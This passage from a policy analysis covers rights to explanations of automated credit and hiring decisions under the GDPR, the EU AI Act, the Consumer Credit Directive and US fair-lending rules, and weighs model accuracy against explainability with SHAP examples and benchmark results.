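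The same procedure covers other people's personal data, such as the list of other people's scores that the Vienna expert wanted. This matters for models that explain a prediction by pointing to similar past borrowers. CK has a right to check that the company's data about her are correct, but the CJEU did not give her the means to check for herself whether the company's explanation matches its model. An authority or a court would have to do that, and it would need technical staff, access to the model and enough time. A company that wants to delay can do so by claiming secrecy. The CJEU gave its judgment more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour, and it only interpreted the law, leaving the Vienna court to apply it.

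The controller first judges whether its own explanation is adequate, and the person can then complain to the data protection authority or go to court. Before the 2025 judgment, this led to different standards. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes how an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the general weights of the factors across all cases. An adviser to the CJEU in the SCHUFA case wanted the reasons for the individual result as well. The Amsterdam approach is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's later ruling, because general weights do not explain one person's result. For example, an applicant might be rejected because of a missed payment even if income carries half the weight overall.

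The 2025 judgment leaves other questions open. Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutionalizing explainability in credit scoring* that current rules still don't settle what counts as a sufficient explanation, how anyone can verify that it is faithful to the model, or how to stop companies from choosing the explanation that suits them. They propose a supervised intermediary that would turn companies' confidential models into standard disclosures for consumers and supervisors. It could check explanations against the model, which CK cannot do, without publishing the model.

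### Whether the duty rules out some models

The GDPR does not ban black boxes. Under Recital 71, organisations should use suitable statistical methods and keep the risk of errors low, as well as explain their decisions, but the regulation does not specify how to weigh accuracy against explainability. The lender may use a black box that makes 100 fewer mistakes than its scorecard, provided that it can explain the decisions.

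But those 100 people do not give the lender a reason to withhold an explanation. The CJEU allowed the right of access to be limited to protect trade secrets and other people's data, after a balancing exercise, but it accepted no such exception for complexity. A lender could try to argue that an explainable model would harm other applicants by misjudging more of them. Under the GDPR, data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against other fundamental rights, but neither of the two judgments addresses this argument.

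So the law indirectly rules out a model for fully automated decisions if nobody can explain its results truthfully and simply. Legal scholars disagree about how many models this affects. In an interview shortly before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, law professor Elena Dubovitskaya said that the GDPR already required explainable predictions, whether the model is understandable in itself or other methods make it so (statworx, *The Role of Explainable AI (XAI) in EU Law Compliance*, 2025). *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) argues from SCHUFA and national cases that explainable AI is essential for meeting the transparency duties. Both positions allow for a black box with a post hoc explanation.

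It is harder to tell whether such explanations are good enough. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) presented legal experts with software-generated explanations and found that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The study appeared a month before the CJEU's judgment, so the experts could not apply the court's standard.

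The methods meet that standard to different degrees. A LIME formula that fits the model badly does not describe the principles "actually applied". An authority might accept a SHAP list as showing which data mattered, but it would have good reason to ask for more, because models A and B produce the same list. A counterfactual is accurate, and the court came close to endorsing it, so it is the legally safest way to keep a black box, at least for lending.

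This route works for almost any model that the deployer can run again on altered data, including a large neural network. What it excludes is mostly a matter of how the deployer uses the model:

- A lender that replaces its model every month and deletes the old version cannot work out what would have changed last month's decision.
- An employer that uses a language model may get different answers when it submits the same CV twice, so it cannot truthfully say that one more year of experience would have made the difference.
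- A model that draws on 500 facts about each applicant makes it difficult to tell people, concisely, which of their data it used.

In the last case, a simpler formula would not help if it still used all 500 facts. The lender would have to use fewer facts, and it could measure how much accuracy it lost. The standard may therefore constrain the number of inputs more than the complexity of the model.

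An interpretable model doesn't guarantee compliance either. Górski points out that even logistic regression takes some expertise to understand, and that a consumer can do little with a table of weights. Górski wants companies to supplement the technical explanation with a justification that gives the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and an argument connecting them to the decision. Górski compares this to a judge who relies on an expert witness. The judge doesn't have to explain what went on in their brain, but must still give reasons and can't just report that the expert decided.

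If courts adopted this view, the choice of model would matter less, because a lender would have to write such a justification for the scorecard as well as for the black box. The argument is persuasive about what consumers need, but it has the same weakness as Muralidharan and Savulescu's proposal. A justification need not match how the model actually reached its decision, and the CJEU's standard requires an account of what the company actually did. A justification can meet both requirements only if someone checks it against the model.

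*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic, arguing that legal and machine reasoning differ so much that a right to an explanation reassures people while misleading them. This is a serious objection to any claim that CK could learn why a deep network associates certain facts with unpaid bills. It is a weaker objection to the limited request that the CJEU upheld, because a company does not have to translate the network's reasoning into legal terms to tell her which data it used and what would have changed the result.

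Górski cites research in which banks tended to prefer simple models that were accurate enough, and confirms this from personal experience. The law may not be the main reason, because the banks wanted to understand their models chiefly so that their own staff could improve them, and explanations for customers came second. This makes it hard to tell how much accuracy, if any, the GDPR has led lenders to give up.

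### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposed text replaced the right not to face an automated decision with a list of conditions under which organisations may take one. It also stated that a company can automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

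Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council, have been more cautious about the wording. In April 2026 the Council's presidency circulated a compromise that kept the present structure, a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to the explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the compromise moved into a recital the point that automation can be "necessary" for a contract without being the only possible way to decide. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council had agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament must also agree to a common text before the law can change, so the existing Article 22 still applies in December 2026.

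Either version would make it easier for a lender to automate loan decisions that its officers could have made. Neither would by itself remove the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), and more people might need that right as more lenders stopped using officers. The duty to build data protection into a system's design now binds controllers, and the April compromise would also extend it to "processors", the companies that handle data on a controller's behalf. A developer that runs a scoring model for a bank as an online service could share some legal responsibility for the model's design, although the bank would still have to explain the refusals.

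## What the EU AI Act requires

The GDPR's duty to explain falls on whoever makes the decision, so a company that only builds and sells a model can usually avoid it. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, regulates such companies directly. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview justifies the law partly on the grounds that it is hard to find out why an AI system made a decision, for example in hiring. But the Act largely lets the developer decide how to balance accuracy and explainability. Many of the people affected by the resulting decisions have a right to an explanation from the deployer.

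### Which systems the duties cover

The main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that count as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices. An AI system that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, also counts as high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

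The European Commission's *Employment* page gives tools that match and rank job applicants as an example of a high-risk use. Some Annex III systems qualify for an exception because they do only narrow or preparatory work, but Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes in *High risk AI systems* that the exception never covers systems that profile people. The law firm McCann FitzGerald reports in *Employment Spotlight* that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone, such as having a recruiter make the final decision, does not change a system's classification. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a company can sometimes avoid Article 22 by having staff make the decision.

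### Two minimums and no rate of exchange

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The developer must declare that level, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The article does not set a numerical level and only requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

Article 13 requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a developer whose system has no such features has nothing to describe. The system must still meet the general requirement, but how demanding that is depends on what "interpret" means, and the Act doesn't define it. If a bank gets an estimate that a borrower has a 12% risk of default, it can interpret the number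 if it knows that about 12 in 100 such borrowers default, but it may not know why this borrower got 12%. A developer could argue that a well-calibrated score with clear instructions is transparent enough.

Article 14, on human oversight, somewhat supports a stricter reading. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. A recruiter who sees only a ranking has little basis for overriding it, and in the experiment with 181 recruiters, participants followed the more accurate system too readily. But the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and a developer can meet it partly through measures left to the deployer.

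Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to acknowledging that accuracy and transparency can conflict. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the developer must consider how the Act's requirements affect one another and aim for "an appropriate balance in implementing the measures to fulfil those requirements". Any remaining risk must be acceptable, and the developer is the first to judge whether it is. The article gives no method for balancing accuracy against transparency.

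In effect, these articles set two minimums. A developer may not sell a model for a high-risk use if it is too inaccurate or too opaque, but can choose freely among the models that pass both tests. If the lender's scorecard, with 1,600 mistakes, and its black box, with 1,500, both pass, the Act permits either. It would still permit either if the gap were 500 mistakes, as long as the scorecard was accurate enough.

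A regulator might derive a stricter rule from Article 9, which covers risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design. If an interpretable model is just as accurate, the regulator could argue that opacity creates an avoidable risk and that the developer must use the interpretable model. That would achieve much of what Rudin proposed without new legislation. However, the regulator would have to show that such a model exists, and none of these articles expressly requires the developer to look for one.

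### The developer's file and its readers

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must write technical documentation covering the items listed in Annex IV. These include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the accuracy for particular groups of people, and why the chosen performance measures suit the system. The developer must also record its "decisions about any possible trade-off" in the technical solutions it adopted to meet the Act's requirements. Those requirements include both accuracy and transparency, so a developer that knowingly gave up some of one for the other must document that decision.

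The technical documentation may contain little about the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because Annex IV does not expressly require developers to report the error rates of models they rejected or to compare their model with an interpretable one. A developer that tried only neural networks could truthfully write that it made no such trade-off, because it had no simpler model to reject. Small companies may also supply the information in a simplified form.

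Few people outside the company are likely to read the file, which is meant for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that governments authorise to assess products. According to the 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, biometric systems such as facial recognition are currently the only Annex III systems that notified bodies assess. Developers of hiring and credit systems assess their own systems. An authority can demand the file later, and a public body that enforces equality law can obtain it through that authority if its work requires it. The employer receives only the instructions for use, and the Act gives a rejected applicant no right to see the file.

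### A hiring tool from developer to applicant

Suppose a software company builds a tool that scores job applications by predicting who would be doing the job well after a year. In this hypothetical example, a neural network misjudges 400 of 2,000 test cases, and a scorecard of qualifications and experience misjudges 440. The company chooses the network, declares an accuracy of 80% in the instructions, records the choice in its documentation and assesses its own compliance. Nobody outside the company has to agree that two percentage points of accuracy justified giving up a readable scorecard.

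An employer buys the tool and receives 500 applications for ten jobs. Article 26 requires the employer to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. The employer also has to tell applicants that it is using the system on them. But it cannot choose which model the tool uses. Its recruiter reads the 50 highest-scoring applications alongside their scores and interviews 15 people.

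An applicant ranked 38th by an employer's software doesn't get an interview and asks why. Under Article 86, the employer owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output, as well as fully automated ones. The employer can easily explain that the software ranked the applications and that the recruiter took the scores into account. The recruiter can say what he thought of her CV, but not why her score was low. A two-year gap in employment may have lowered it, or the network may have failed to recognise a foreign qualification. The employer can't tell which unless the developer built in a way to find out.

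Her rank and the recruiter's own reasons would satisfy a narrow reading of Article 86. The European consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under the article must let people challenge decisions effectively. She can't effectively challenge a low score without knowing what lowered it. The CJEU used similar reasoning when it interpreted the GDPR's right to an explanation, so courts may well prefer BEUC's reading, although the two laws are worded differently.

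If they do, the employer has a duty that it may be unable to fulfil, because the developer chose the model. Article 86 gives the applicant a claim only against the employer, and Article 13 does not reliably solve this problem. It ties the "appropriate type and degree of transparency" to the obligations in one section of the Act, which includes Article 26 but not Article 86. A developer could therefore argue that it has done enough if the employer can operate and monitor the tool, even if the employer can't answer the applicant. An authority might reply that using a hiring tool "appropriately" includes being able to explain its results, but the text does not settle the point.

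An employer with enough bargaining power can insist on an explanation feature before it signs the contract. The Act requires a developer and its component suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access, but it doesn't require the same of a developer and its customers. Some employers may not anticipate the problem. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, a compliance adviser's article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes deployers treating their duties as "the vendor's job".

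By contrast, an employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs can legally become the developer and take on the developer's duties, because it has put the chatbot to a high-risk use. The chatbot's maker must then normally supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the employer would have to document and justify a model that it did not build and may be unable to inspect.

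Supervision can also be divided. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a hiring tool based on it, the Commission's AI Office supervises that company and can order it to explain the system, while national authorities supervise the employers that buy the tool. An applicant who thought the model was too opaque and the employer had explained it badly would have one complaint for the AI Office and another for a national authority.

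### Who cannot use Article 86

Article 86 covers only some of the uses listed in Annex III. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15* explains that the article excludes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also excludes AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, including most medical devices. Annex III includes a few health uses, such as the triage of emergency patients, but a patient whose doctor relied on an ordinary diagnostic device has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

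The Act therefore gives patients and job applicants almost opposite protections. A notified body normally checks a high-risk medical device before doctors can use it, but the patient cannot demand an explanation under the Act. A job applicant can demand one, even though no outside body has to check the hiring tool before it goes on sale.

EU or national law can restrict the right further, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In the example, the 450 applicants below the recruiter's cut-off can probably rely on the GDPR, because nobody read their applications and the software alone decided their cases. The applicant ranked 38th is more likely to need Article 86, because a person considered her application, and the new right would add most in cases like hers. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, called the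 right's added value questionable if the GDPR already contains such a right, but argued that it could still be useful.

The Act also lets countries adopt laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers than its own rules, according to the amended text compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A country might use this provision to require explainable hiring tools, although it is unclear whether it covers applicants as well as employees.

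### Technical standards

European standards organisations write detailed specifications, called harmonised standards, at the Commission's request. These may eventually define "appropriate" and "sufficiently" more precisely. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to a standard, a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A standard could, for instance, specify how to test a hiring tool's accuracy, which would make it harder for a developer to pick a flattering measure.

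The standards are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, gives their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are unfinished. A developer with no standard to follow must describe its own solutions in detail in its file. The Commission must also issue guidelines on the developer's duties and, since the Omnibus, on the deployer's duties in Article 26.

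Finished standards might still not settle how to balance accuracy against explainability. They can specify separate tests for accuracy and explanations, but deciding how many extra mistakes an explanation is worth requires a value judgement. The citizens' juries gave very different answers for hiring and for kidney transplants. If a standard set a figure for hiring, a technical committee would be making that judgement on behalf of all job applicants.

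### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI is separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, which is still under negotiation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The high-risk duties would otherwise have begun to apply on 2 August 2026. The main dates are now:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit.
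- **2 August 2028** for AI in the products covered by Annex I, including medical devices.
- **2 August 2030** for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities.

The Omnibus did not reword Articles 9, 13, 14, 15, 26 or 86, or Annex IV, but changed how some of them will work. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify where product laws already give equal or better protection, and it can then limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to the products those laws cover. Products that meet the cybersecurity rules in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting those in Article 15. The simplified form for technical documentation, previously reserved for small and medium-sized companies, is now also open to companies that have just outgrown that category.

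Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027. The Act also exempts systems already on the market before the high-risk duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A job applicant rejected in December 2026 could cite Article 86, but the employer would have a strong argument that the article doesn't yet apply to its hiring tool.

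If a developer lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool that uses a neural network before 2 December 2027, it can go on selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Replacing the neural network with a scorecard would probably count as a significant change, and the tool would then have to meet all of them. Some developers may therefore have a reason to keep an opaque model that they would otherwise have replaced.

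### Too demanding or too vague

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only gave Brussels more time. This view of the changes is largely right for a hiring tool, since its developer will have to document much the same things in 2027 as it would have in 2026.

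Other critics find the law unclear. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15's requirements on robustness and cybersecurity. The accuracy requirement is in the same sentence, and the undefined word "appropriate" applies to all three.

Both criticisms can be true. The developer of the hiring tool has to describe its data, tests, design choices and monitoring plans, which is a burden for a small company. Yet it could probably complete the paperwork with either the network or the scorecard. The paperwork does little for the rejected applicant unless an authority reads it and is willing to question the choice of model.

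There is a good case for open wording. The Act covers both CV-sorting software and robot-assisted surgery, and people can reasonably want a different balance in each. A fixed figure could also become outdated as interpretable models improve. But open wording leaves the meaning of "appropriate" to be decided for each use, and in hiring and credit, developers make that decision first for their own products. Authorities cannot enforce the high-risk duties against that choice until December 2027.

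## Explaining credit decisions

Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give specific reasons to applicants they refuse. This is required by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending, and by Regulation B, the rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes under it. Neither makes an exception for complicated models, so a lender using a black-box model needs a way to get truthful reasons from it.

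### Reasons from a scorecard

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give its reasons or explain how to get them. Under Regulation B, the reasons must be specific, so telling applicants that they missed the pass mark or fell short of the lender's internal standards isn't enough.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, accepts two ways of finding the main reasons in a scorecard. The lender compares the applicant's points for each fact with the average for either applicants who only just passed or all applicants, and the facts with the largest shortfalls are the main reasons. A lender may use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either.

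Suppose an illustrative scorecard has a pass mark of 200, and an applicant scores 155:

| | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 30 | 45 | 15 | 62 | 32 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 25 | 50 | 25 | 53 | 28 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 35 | 20 | 36 | 21 |
| Income | 40 | 42 | 2 | 50 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 45 | 30 | −15 | 32 | −13 |
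| Total | 155 | 202 | 47 | 233 | 78 |

She lost the most points on her use of credit and time in the job when compared with people who barely passed, but on missed payments and use of credit when compared with all applicants. A lender that gives only two reasons can therefore leave out the missed payments by choosing the first comparison. Giving three reasons would avoid this. The commentary sets no number, but says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

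The notice can also be very brief. The lender may write "time in current job" without adding that hers was too short. She wouldn't learn that she was 45 points below the pass mark, or what would have earned her those points. She would learn more from the kind of counterfactual explanation that the CJEU came close to endorsing.

### Reasons from a boosted model

A boosted model has no table of points to read from, because each of its many trees can combine several facts. The lender has to construct one, often with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. On a scorecard, the common version of SHAP that treats the inputs as independent gives exactly the official calculation. If $s_i$ is the applicant's points for fact $i$ and $\bar{s}_i$ is the average in the comparison group, the SHAP value is

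$$\phi_i = s_i - \bar{s}_i$$

which is the shortfall with its sign reversed. SHAP is therefore a natural extension of the official methods to more complex models. Hall (2017) demonstrates this in a public notebook of code, which trains a boosted model on credit card records and turns its SHAP values into reasons for a refusal.

Suppose the boosted model gives the same applicant a 24% risk of default. The lender refuses anyone above 15%, and the people it only just approves have an average risk of 14%. SHAP has to account for the difference of ten percentage points:

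| Input | Percentage points added to her risk |
|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 4 |
| Payments missed in the past year | 2 |
| Payments missed in the past two years | 2 |
| Longest delay in paying a bill | 2 |
| Time in current job | 1.5 |
| Income | −1.5 |

The lender then has to do several things before it can write the notice:

1. It has to justify the comparison group, because SHAP's answer changes with the group just as the scorecard's did.
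2. It has to combine inputs that measure nearly the same thing. Her use of credit has the largest single figure, but the three inputs about late payment add six points between them, so late payment is the main reason. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, warn that SHAP sometimes spreads importance across closely related inputs, or gives one a positive value and the other a negative one.
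3. It has to describe each reason in words the applicant can understand, without changing what the model used.
4. It should change the facts it plans to cite and run the model again. If her risk stayed at 24% without the late payments, they would be a poor reason to give her, whatever SHAP's figures.

The commentary doesn't mention such a test, but it does require reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender scored. It assumes that each factor has its own score. In a boosted model, the effect of one fact can depend on another, so there may be no official result to compare with SHAP's. An additive model that scores each fact separately avoids this problem, because the lender can read the points from its curves.

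### The withdrawn circulars

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. Lenders could not use their lack of understanding of a model as an excuse.

A second CFPB circular (2024), released in September 2023 and published the following April, covers lenders that give reasons that are too vague. If a lender refused someone because its model counted their profession against them, it would probably break the law by citing "insufficient projected income". A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to name the type or location of the shop, since "purchasing history" would be too broad.

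The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025. They were policy statements that created no legal duties, so withdrawing them didn't change the law on reasons. ECOA still requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and Regulation B requires those to be the principal reasons. If the real reason isn't on a sample form, a lender can't tick the closest one instead. A lender can't meet these requirements without knowing which factors produced the refusal.

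The withdrawal did remove official examples of how specific a reason must be. A lender might now argue that "income" fairly describes a reason based on profession. That argument would be weak if the model never scored income, because the commentary requires reasons to relate to the factors "actually considered or scored". The withdrawal also suggests that the CFPB is less interested in enforcing specificity, although other agencies, state officials and applicants can still sue lenders.

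### Discrimination claims and the need to understand a model

Until July 2026, Regulation B also gave lenders a reason to understand their models as a whole. It recognised disparate-impact claims, which concern practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. A lender could defend such a practice if the practice met a legitimate business need that no less harmful method could reasonably meet equally well.

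Suppose a model approves 70% of white applicants and 55% of Black applicants. If removing one input, such as length of residence, raised the approval rate for Black applicants to 62% without making the model less accurate, the lender would have had trouble defending that input. To find out whether such a change was possible, the lender had to identify which inputs widened the gap and build models without them. The same work could show whether a simpler model would be good enough.

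The CFPB's rule of 22 April 2026 removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, effective 21 July. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, sets out the old and new wording. The regulation now states that the effects test, its name for the disparate-impact standard, does not apply under ECOA. Using a neutral criterion as a proxy for a protected trait still counts as discrimination if the lender intends to favour or disadvantage people. The rule did not change the duty to give reasons.

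A lender covered only by the new rule has less need to investigate its model, and the rule may even discourage it from doing so. If its analysts report that an input acts as a stand-in for race and the lender keeps using it, a plaintiff could cite the report as evidence of intent, although knowing about a disparity doesn't prove that the lender intended it.

Few large lenders can rely on the new rule alone. Disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and home equity loans, and under some state laws. Courts can also reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. According to NCLC, the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the rule, but has not asked the court to suspend it in the meantime. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports another lawsuit, filed on 29 October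 by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers. Lenders are fighting the state rules too. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the industry's argument that New Jersey's rule pushes lenders towards choices based on race.

A national lender may therefore keep testing its mortgage model for disparate impact but stop testing its credit card model, at least in states without such a law.

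### What bank supervisors expect

Banks also have to satisfy supervisors, who worry about losses from bad models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted the same text. The OCC's Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

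The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* treats complexity as a source of risk and says that using a model effectively depends on clearly understanding its limitations. It doesn't require anyone to understand how the model reaches each result. Banks should check that a model's design is sound, but where it isn't practical to evaluate the underlying theory, they can use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank could compare its boosted model with a scorecard, find that the boosted model predicts better, and never explain it. The comparison would measure how much accuracy the bank would lose by using the scorecard, but the guidance doesn't tell the bank to choose the scorecard if the loss is small.

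The guidance recommends understanding the design, data and performance of an outside supplier's model, while accepting that the supplier may keep the code and method secret.

Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, notes that the text of the earlier guidance, SR 11-7, set no asset threshold. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new version places less emphasis on separating the staff who check models from those who build them. That could weaken internal resistance to opaque models, because a checker who reports to the developer may be reluctant to ask whether a simpler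 model would have been enough.

The guidance covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. A bank that replaced its boosted model with a language model would no longer be covered by the guidance, even though the language model would be harder to explain. The bank would still have to give refused applicants specific reasons under ECOA, and could not safely rely on explanations the language model generated. The OCC announced in its bulletin that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

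### The EU's new right for borrowers

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to an explanation more than a year before the AI Act's duties on credit models begin. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for human intervention if a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. The lender must then give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

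The right applies even if a loan officer makes the final decision, because automated processing only has to form part of the assessment. Borrowers therefore don't need to show, as they did in the SCHUFA case, that the lender relied heavily on a score. But the directive generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000, not mortgages, and it takes effect through national laws. Where it applies, Article 86 of the AI Act may add little.

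The directive doesn't state how much accuracy a lender should give up to provide this explanation. The right to a review may be harder to satisfy than the right to an explanation. An officer who can see only the boosted model's estimate of 24% can check the applicant's data, but has little basis for deciding whether the estimate is reasonable. With the scorecard, the officer could see that the applicant lost points because she had been in her job only a short time, and could accept evidence that she had moved to a better one.

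European bank supervisors also favor simplicity, which the American guidance does not. Schwartz and colleagues cite a European Banking Authority discussion paper on models used to set banks' capital, which advises against complex designs when simpler ones give similar results. Following that advice requires knowing how similar the results are.

### What complex models gain in predicting default

*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study for the American research organisation FinRegLab, compared models on credit bureau records for accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. Logistic regression, the usual method behind lenders' scorecards, reached an AUC of 0.8653. XGBoost, a boosted ensemble, scored 0.0178 higher. In 10,000 pairs of one defaulter and one person who repaid, XGBoost would rank 178 more correctly than logistic regression.

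They also simulated a cautious lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 3%. Logistic regression approved 65.18% of applicants. XGBoost approved 2.5 percentage points more, and at least 9% fewer of the people who went on to default got through. For 10,000 applicants, the gain might look like this, if 1% of the borrowers approved by logistic regression default:

| | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Change |
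|---|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 6,518 | 6,768 | +250 |
| Loans that default | 65 | 59 | −6 |
| Loans repaid | 6,453 | 6,709 | +256 |

If each repaid loan earns $200 and each default costs $5,000, the lender gains $51,200 from the extra good loans and saves $30,000 on defaults, for a total of $81,200, or about $8 per applicant. The 1% default rate and the dollar amounts are illustrative. Applicants gain too, since 250 more of them get a loan. A rule requiring logistic regression would take away those loans to give the other refused applicants a clearer reason.

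For lenders that accept more risk, with cut-offs of 5% and 7%, XGBoost raised approvals by less or reduced them, but it reduced lending to future defaulters by more. Some subprime lenders that adopted it would therefore refuse more people, each of whom would be entitled to reasons drawn from a model that is harder to explain.

These results are probably close to the largest gain XGBoost could make on such data. Zhao and Cochran built it to predict as well as possible, using as many inputs as it could, while many banks allow far fewer. The test accounts came from almost the same period as the training data, so the gap might change in a recession. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, two large lenders, supported the publication.

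Better data can also improve accuracy without a more complex model. Adding bank account records to logistic regression raised its AUC by 0.0029 and approvals by half a percentage point. These gains were much smaller than those from XGBoost, but the sample contained few people with little or no credit history, who probably benefit most from such records.

More importantly, the study doesn't measure how much accuracy an explainable model has to give up, because it included no additive model. Schwartz and colleagues tested one on loans from Lending Club, an American platform that matched borrowers with investors. They trained their models on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. EBM, the explainable additive model, was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.6744, compared with 0.6687 for XGBoost and 0.6653 for logistic regression.

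The models were not tuned extensively, so a better-tuned XGBoost might have won. The scores are also much lower than FinRegLab's, which suggests that any model would have less to learn from these data. But the result shows that beating logistic regression doesn't prove a lender needs a black box.

EBM also predicted almost as well with ten of the 87 inputs as with all of them, which makes it much easier to write an accurate notice. But Zhao and Cochran found that, on bureau data, removing even the least useful inputs generally made XGBoost's predictions worse. A lender would have to test which pattern holds for its own records.

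Even EBM can produce a strange explanation. When Schwartz and colleagues let it combine pairs of facts, it rated people with high incomes and small loans as riskier than people with low incomes and large loans. Including nine such pairs improved its results by at most 0.4% on one measure, so a lender could leave them out with little loss in performance.

### Boosted models that follow common sense

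Lenders can also keep a boosted model and add a monotonicity constraint, which forces the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a fact changes. An additional missed payment, for example, can then never lower the predicted risk. The model is still a black box, but some absurd explanations become impossible. The German model described earlier could not have refused a loan and approved a slightly larger one if its designers had constrained the loan amount.

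In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured how much monotonicity constraints worsen predictions on five public datasets, averaging the results for three kinds of boosted model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), so an increase means worse predictions.

| | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
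|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer borrowers) | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

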